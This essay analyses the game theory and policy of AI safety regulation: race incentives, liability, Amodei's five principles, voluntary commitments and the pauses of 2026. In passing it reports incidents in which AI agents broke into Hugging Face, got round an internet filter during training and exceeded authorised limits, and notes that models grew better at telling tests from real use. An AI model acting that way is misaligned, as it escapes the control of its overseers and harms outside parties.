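A small game shows how competition can lead companies to a result that none of them wants. Companies A and B each choose whether to use a safeguard (be careful) or skip it (be careless). The numbers, which are invented, represent what each company earns and leave out harm to anyone else.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
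| A is careless | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If company B uses the safeguard, company A earns 10 by using it too and 12 by skipping it. If B skips it, A earns 6 by using it and 8 by skipping it. A therefore earns more by skipping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip it and earn 8 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because even a company that fully believes its rival's promise earns more by breaking its own.

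Now suppose the law takes 3 from any company that skips the safeguard. If its rival is careful, a careless company now earns 9, which is less than the 10 it would earn by being careful. If its rival is careless, it earns 5, when being careful would earn it 6. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, so each earns 10 and neither pays the penalty.

Both companies are better off under a law that threatens to fine them, so it isn't hypocritical for an executive to ask for one. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. But in a prisoner's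 dilemma, a company that stops alone loses to the others, and a rule that binds them all prevents that loss. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). A company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up could ask for the same things.

The penalty has to be more than 2, which is what each company gains by being careless, and companies have to be likely to face it. If the authority catches only half of careless companies, a fine of 3 costs them 1.5 on average, and both still skip the safeguard. For that fine to work, the authority would have to catch more than two-thirds of them. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would probably not deter a large developer if skipping a test brought a release forward by a week, though bad publicity might.

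A law can also impose a requirement without penalizing carelessness. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for governing AI, built around a compulsory evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes in its review that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. A company would have to undergo the evaluation but could ignore a bad result. CAISI might often miss the deadline, since its budget is only $15 million, according to Third Way.

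Koonin objects that no jurisdiction can constrain AI capabilities by itself, because the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. In the game, if the penalty applies to A but not to a foreign company B, A will be careful, B will be careless, and A will earn 6 instead of the 8 it would have earned without the law. The people whom A might have harmed are safer, but A has good reason to lobby against the law unless something also restrains B.

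*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more elaborate model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The danger increases with the number of teams and with how much they dislike a rival winning. It decreases if skill adds much more speed than giving up safety does, because a team with a clear lead can be careful and still win.

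Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking slightly less care might be enough to win. This is a reason for caution about laws that make companies disclose how capable their models are, but it applies much less to laws that make them disclose how carefully they test those models. The paper's model also assumes a single race with one winner, and it leaves out customers and courts.

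### When trust is enough

In the table, a company that is careless while its rival is careful earns 12, which assumes that it gets ahead and nobody objects to its carelessness. In reality it might lose customers or employees. Suppose it earns only 9 and the other numbers stay the same. If its rival is careful, a company now earns more by being careful too (10 instead of 9). If its rival is careless, it still earns more by being careless (8 instead of 6). In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, each company wants to do what it expects the other to do, so both can settle on being careful without a law.

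A should be careful only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, A earns about 8.7 either way, since being careful earns 10 × ⅔ + 6 × ⅓ and being careless earns 9 × ⅔ + 8 × ⅓. A fine of 1, which would be useless in the prisoner's dilemma, lowers this threshold to one-third. So even people who think that AI companies can learn to trust each other have a reason to support a mild law. Independent evaluators who confirm that B really uses the safeguard would also help. They wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would be careless even if it knew that B was careful.

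In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but that companies could partly solve this problem themselves by cooperating. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from mutual care, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by being careless alone, or lose more if everyone is careless. Lowering the 12 to 9 changes only the gain from being careless alone, and that is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

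Repetition can also help. Companies release models every few months, so each can threaten to stop being careful if the other cheats. With the original numbers, a company that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, because both companies will earn 8 instead of 10. The threat works if a company values each round at least half as much as the one before. It fails if the companies can't see each other cheat, or if they believe that whoever wins the next round will be too far ahead to catch. People who expect AI to start building its own successors soon are especially likely to believe that.

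It is hard to say which game the industry is playing. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). No law required either delay, so some care is evidently profitable, or the companies are willing to lose money on it. But six weeks is short, and both companies could expect a law. Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, will take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

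The American nuclear industry is probably the best example of successful self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which their experts inspect each other's plants. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), whose author is on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. The companies cooperated because an accident at one firm would have destroyed public confidence in all of them. The article adds that firms in other self-regulating industries act partly because they fear the government will otherwise impose harsher rules, and that the American government may no longer be able to make AI companies believe this threat. Without it, a similar institute for AI would have to rely mostly on the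 companies' fear that one firm's disaster would hurt them all.

Lawfare describes a compromise modelled on finance, in which an industry body writes binding rules that the government must approve and can change. Every major frontier company except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members, but the forum has no legal authority and membership is voluntary. City Journal favours self-regulation as the most promising way to get sensible measures. In the game's terms, the body Lawfare describes could impose the penalty of 3, while a voluntary body would depend on mutual trust.

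### Whether existing law and customers already reward care

Huang argues that existing law holds AI companies responsible for what they do. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, suggested in September 2026 that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Together, their arguments imply that companies already have an interest in being careful, because carelessness exposes them to lawsuits and lost business.

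Lina Khan, a critic of the industry who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, supports much of what Huang says about the law. In *Slippery slop*, she argues that existing law already applies to AI companies. Product liability covers defective and dangerous goods, negligence law covers careless conduct, and consumer protection law covers some failures to take precautions. Several judges have ruled, at an early stage of the cases, that lawsuits against AI companies can go ahead. Executives can be personally liable, and criminal law covers the worst cases.

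Liability also has advantages over regulation. In the example of the $50 million safeguard, a company that had to pay for the whole $10 billion accident would save $100 million on average by buying the safeguard, so it would buy it without being told to. Regulators don't have to understand how the model works or guess which test will matter next year. The company, which knows most about its own product, decides how to prevent harm and pays only if it causes harm.

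Amodei himself provides some of the best evidence that the market rewards care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei has an interest in the answer, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. But talented engineers are scarce, so companies plausibly try to please them.

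Advocates of binding rules reply that liability works badly for the harms they fear most, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the example could pay at most $4 billion, the safeguard would save it only $40 million, so the company would not adopt it. The Common Dreams article adds that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, a privilege that makes sense if insurance or other funds will compensate victims, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate.

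Victims must also prove who hurt them. If a criminal uses an AI model to write an attack program, investigators may never find out which model it was, or whether the criminal could have written the program without it. If victims could prove their case for only a third of the losses, the safeguard would save the company about $33 million, and the company would again choose not to adopt it.

Courts are also slow. According to Khan, Meta began governing itself around 2018, and it took almost a decade for jury trials to reveal that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. In California in 1884, a court effectively ended hydraulic mining, in which miners washed away hillsides with jets of water to reach gold. The Los Angeles Times cites this as an example of regulation that came too late, since the mining had already devastated the Sacramento Valley. The case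 could also support Huang's argument, because a court stopped the harm without waiting for a new law.

Customers mostly notice harm to themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused no reported harm to OpenAI's customers, so those customers had little direct reason to leave. And if every company skips a safeguard, a victim who sues for negligence will find it harder to show that a reasonable company would have used it.

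These replies are weaker than they may seem, at least for harms short of extinction. The largest developers are very rich. Anthropic prepared to sell shares at a prospective valuation near $2 trillion, so it could presumably pay for a disaster at California's $1 billion threshold, though a valuation is not cash and the share price would fall when victims sued. The Hugging Face attack was not hard to trace either, since OpenAI identified its own agents within days. Regulators can be as slow as courts, and a bankrupt company can't pay a fine any more than it can pay damages.

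Under a binding safeguard, an authority can fine a company for skipping a test before anyone gets hurt, which even better lawsuits can't do. At that point the fine is small enough for the company to pay, and nobody has to prove what caused an accident. Liability probably gives large developers decent incentives to prevent moderate, traceable harm, but it is much less likely to be enough when the harm is enormous or can't be traced to its source.

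Amodei takes roughly this view. In passages that thezvi quotes, he writes that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. He also disagrees that liability alone would ensure safety. Khan agrees with Huang that existing law applies but concludes that Congress must still legislate and consider mandatory testing and truly independent supervision.

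### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei had already called for binding regulation modeled on aviation's, the Los Angeles Times reported. In his September essay, he explained why he now also wanted AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that existing models had dangerous tendencies, which would matter more as the models became more capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that included China.

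Khan summarises that plan as letting the companies police themselves while the government only grants an antitrust exemption and holds talks with China. This is a little unfair, because Amodei also asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. But the September plan did rely heavily on agreements between companies. The second essay, of 30 November, is much more explicit that companies should be compelled by law. It names five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives many of the details and notes that the law would apply only to frontier companies.

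- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts to train the model or use it in-house, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
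- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Banking has a precedent, in supervisors who work inside banks.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work could continue during it.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds. If a model passed one without matching improvements in safety and security, the government could block its training or deployment. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no specific thresholds.

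The speed limit is the most unusual idea. Amodei wants it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without human involvement. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it could soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The limit would give researchers time to study a new model before it influenced the next one, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. It would also weaken the temptation to be careless in the prisoner's dilemma. A company that rushed out a new model couldn't immediately use it to extend its lead, so the payoff for being careless alone would fall below 12.

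Anthropic is testing a voluntary waiting period of only 14 days. One would expect a short wait like this if the incentive argument is right, since a company that waits alone bears the full disadvantage of the delay, whereas a common rule would make its competitors wait too. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times adds that he may lengthen the wait and believes even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

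The five principles go well beyond SB 53. They include the power to block a model, as in the European Union, and extend that power to training and internal use. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. To deal with competitors abroad, he would also tighten controls on chip exports to China and on remote access to data centres from China. But he rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely.

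### Critics who find the principles too weak

Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay the same day by promoting the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. The comparison holds only if the danger is real and there is no safe way to continue. Amodei thinks that careful development can make the risks very small, so he and Sanders disagree about how dangerous continued development is as well as about how to respond.

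Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He says nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The effect of a wait depends partly on how long each new generation takes to build. If a developer would otherwise take six months, a 90-day wait during which researchers can still use the old model might slow it only slightly. If AI cut that time to two weeks, the same wait would make each generation take several times longer. The rule would slow development most in the situation that worries Amodei most, but it would permit a great deal of acceleration before then. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them.

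Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make the more basic objection that regulating models case by case cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably how dangerous a model may become. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Thezvi, who would like the principles to succeed, has a similar worry about risk assessments. He doesn't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game.

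Their objection is that a law can make carelessness more expensive than care only if the regulator can recognise carelessness. Suppose it fines 80 per cent of careless companies but also, by mistake, 20 per cent of careful ones. With a fine of 3, a careless company pays 2.4 on average and a careful one pays 0.6. The difference of 1.8 is less than the 2 that a company gains by being careless, so both companies in the prisoner's dilemma still skip the safeguard. A fine of 4 would be enough to change this. But if the regulator can't tell careless companies from careful ones, it fines both equally often, and no fine is large enough.

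Some evidence suggests that models are getting harder to judge. The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous model might behave well during testing. Westover and Sheffield's objection is therefore strong against the testing and pacing principles, which require someone to decide whether a particular model is safe enough. It is weaker against the other principles. An inspector who can't predict what a model will do can still check whether the company secured the model's weights or ran the monitors it promised. A waiting period requires someone to judge whether a new model is much more capable than the last, which is easier than judging whether it is safe.

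The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, ideally before anyone builds one. The temporary pause would require fewer judgements, since officials would not have to separate safe models from dangerous ones. But it would also stop careful developers, and anyone who thinks regulators can distinguish them from careless ones will consider that a needless loss.

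## Industry norms: what companies promised, what they kept and how lawmakers used it

Frontier developers already follow many voluntary rules, some of which they wrote for themselves and others they promised to governments. Opponents of new laws cite the promises that companies kept, while supporters cite the ones they dropped. Legislators in several places have turned company practice into legal duties.

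### What the companies promised

President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments: to test their models adversarially, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

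The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The government later rescinded the order but left the commitments in place.

Companies were also writing their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they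 couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the most recent of these promises. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump, as reported in Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company undertook to have:

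1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

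The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not settle on a common auditor or testing method. The four undertakings do not include publishing the auditor's findings, so outsiders may find it hard to tell who is complying.

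### Whether they kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the 2023 promises most thoroughly. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on every one. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (76 per cent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

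The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Cohere scored between 43 and 53 per cent, and Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6. (The individual scores listed for those eight average only 42.9, so at least one is probably a misprint.)

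Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but it could be at most 20.8 because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7 per cent. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The best average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, overstates what companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points anyway.

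A company that scored zero didn't necessarily break its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. A company that never mentions its excellent security would score lower than one that describes its mediocre security well. Points can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. They note that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations.

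The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models, so they would presumably have done it without signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited the way they did business.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and harsher assessment. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

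| Company | Share of the 2023 commitments with public evidence, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. All nine companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI much more powerful than today's. The highest grade in that category was a D+.

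The two assessments rank these four companies in nearly the same order, but 83 per cent sounds better than a C. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done at least something it had promised, while the institute's experts asked whether its precautions were adequate. A company can fully keep a modest promise and still be unsafe. In the debate about mandatory safeguards, the first score is evidence about whether companies can be trusted, and the second about whether what they promise is enough.

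Some of the institute's own views affect the grades. Its 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the method doesn't suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may explain some of its low marks, but a company that publishes its models' weights can still publish a safety framework. The institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one and found that Z.ai had none, two years after both companies (Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu) had promised one in Seoul. Because they had promised to publish the frameworks, this is unusually clear evidence of a broken promise.

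For most other promises, outsiders have to take the company's word. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade the protection of weights because companies disclose so little about it. The Hugging Face attack shows how much published documents can leave out. OpenAI had received some of the best marks in both assessments. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, OpenAI's agents had already found the weakness in its test environment, but readers of the company's safety documents could not have known that.

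### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it could hardly persuade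 other companies or governments to act on such evidence.

The second reason was that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described a level of security that would keep the best-equipped states from stealing a model's weights, and had judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining its higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

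Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement.

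Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It follows some of the industry-wide recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It publishes a "roadmap" of goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review.

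These reasons don't all support the same change. Trouble with measuring capabilities is a reason to replace the thresholds with better ones, or to pause when the evidence is unclear, but not much of a reason to stop promising to pause. The case for dropping the pledge rests on competition, and it closely matches the main argument for binding rules. It is telling that even a company with a reputation for caution admitted it couldn't accept being bound when its rivals weren't. Anthropic draws much the same conclusion and writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers. The claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe is weaker, because it assumes that the company pausing is more careful than its rivals, and every company can believe that about itself.

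People disagree about how much the old pledge was worth. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many readers had misunderstood it. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it has now basically given up on firm barriers to releasing a model. Both could be right. If a company may revise a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can learn from it what the company plans now, but not much about what it will do under pressure. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

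The rewrite also came seven weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent it. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A law that enforces whatever a company writes down gives the company a reason to make modest commitments in the enforceable document and put more ambitious ones elsewhere. SB 53's ban on false statements about risk management presumably still applies to both documents.

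The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

### The pauses of 2026

Yet later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some work, though no law required it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier training for several weeks.

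In September, an OpenAI agent got round an internet filter during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. At the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their next flagship models, Anthropic by at least six weeks.

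These pauses are good evidence against the most cynical view of the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, said in July that they were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Two months later OpenAI held back a model because of its own test results. The pauses also count against the view that companies will only stop together. Earlier in the year, both companies had endorsed slowing down only if well-resourced rivals in several countries did the same under terms everyone could verify, but they then stopped some work on their own.

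These pauses are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough. Most followed an incident, so they limited further damage but did nothing to prevent the first breach. The November delays are the main exception. All the pauses were short or had no fixed end, and the company chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to look careful, because its agents had just broken into another company's computers.

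Executives who stand to lose money from a pause may also be the people who decide on it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. An official with the power to block a model wouldn't have this conflict of interest, but would know less about the model. OpenAI stopped within days of making some discoveries that might have taken an outside authority months to make.

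Anthropic paused after withdrawing its promise to pause, which makes written pledges look like a poor guide to what companies will or won't do. But a pledge still gives outsiders something specific to hold a company to. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in advance what conditions would have to hold before it resumed training, so when either resumes, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its word.

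### Four ways a norm enters the debate about law

Trump and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have both used the accord to argue that a law is unnecessary. When Trump signed it, he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cato argues that rules made in advance are often too prescriptive, whereas the accord lets companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence and can find a faulty process before anyone gets hurt. It also argues that public promises are enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks one.

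Whether the commission could win such a case depends on how precisely the company worded its promise. The commission would have to show that a company claimed to have "robust" controls and didn't have them, and Cato itself asks who would decide what "robust" means. The 2023 commitments were vague too. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed in almost a quarter of cases, even though they used the same rubric, and the researchers blame vague wording for many of those disagreements. A judge would probably also find it hard to decide whether a company had kept such a promise.

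Cato also objects that the accord doesn't bind new companies that haven't signed it, and that smaller companies had no say in standards that may later apply to them. It worries most about the government, whose powers the accord doesn't define. Officials could fine a company that fails an audit, or effectively ban its product by other means, such as export controls. The administration had already done something similar. According to NDTV, it blocked Anthropic on 12 June 2026 from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, on national security grounds, and lifted the ban on 30 June. So even under a voluntary system, the government can stop a company's model without warning. Cato doesn't conclude that Congress should legislate, but a statute specifying what officials may do, and when, would be the obvious way to address its complaint.

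**Norms as a trial run and a template.** The evidence for this use is the strongest of the four. Anthropic reports that its policy and similar ones helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but thezvi agrees about the two American laws in a post that also criticises the company. The frameworks that SB 53 requires also closely resemble the ones leading companies had been writing since 2023.

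Voluntary commitments are useful as a trial run partly because some of them fail. If a legislature had written Anthropic's original thresholds into law in 2023, it would have had to amend them when it became unclear whether a model had crossed them. In the 2023 commitments, companies made public promises, but nobody arranged to check whether they kept them, a fault that Wang and colleagues want future agreements to correct. Several signatories also promised to guard model weights although they mostly didn't develop models.

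Laws have also improved industry norms. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In July 2026, Illinois made yearly outside audits mandatory, almost three months before six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. The Illinois law may have influenced that promise, though bills in Congress contained similar ideas.

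Companies' promises may limit what lawmakers ask for. Once companies have promised something, requiring it by law seems moderate and requiring more seems extreme. The evidence for this is circumstantial. New York dropped a conditional ban on deployment and settled for a law close to what the large companies already did. California rejected SB 1047 and a year later passed SB 53, which was less strict. But lawmakers had other reasons to retreat, including Governor Hochul's objections in New York, and the companies were lobbying at the same time. Illinois and the European Union went further than industry practice, so the limit can't be very firm.

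This effect can also occur without any legislator voting for it. Companies set the thresholds in their own frameworks, so if they agree among themselves that less caution is normal, their legal duties shrink along with their promises.

Cato thinks courts might come to treat the accord as custom, and so as a benchmark of reasonable care, which could give it some force even against companies that never signed. It warns that this would take time because someone has to bring a case first. It also thinks audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake.

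The best evidence of how courts treat industry norms comes from outside AI. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A victim can therefore use an industry norm against an AI developer that fell below it, but meeting the norm doesn't fully protect a developer. Companies may also be wary of promising much, since a lawyer could use each broken promise against them.

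### What happened in the chemical industry

Norms could prepare the way for a law by helping to establish what it should contain, or delay one by making people think they don't need it. AI's norms are too recent to show which effect is larger, but economists and management researchers have studied older industries for longer.

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on the toxic chemicals that American plants released from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies in the programme polluted more than comparable companies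 to begin with, and then improved more slowly.

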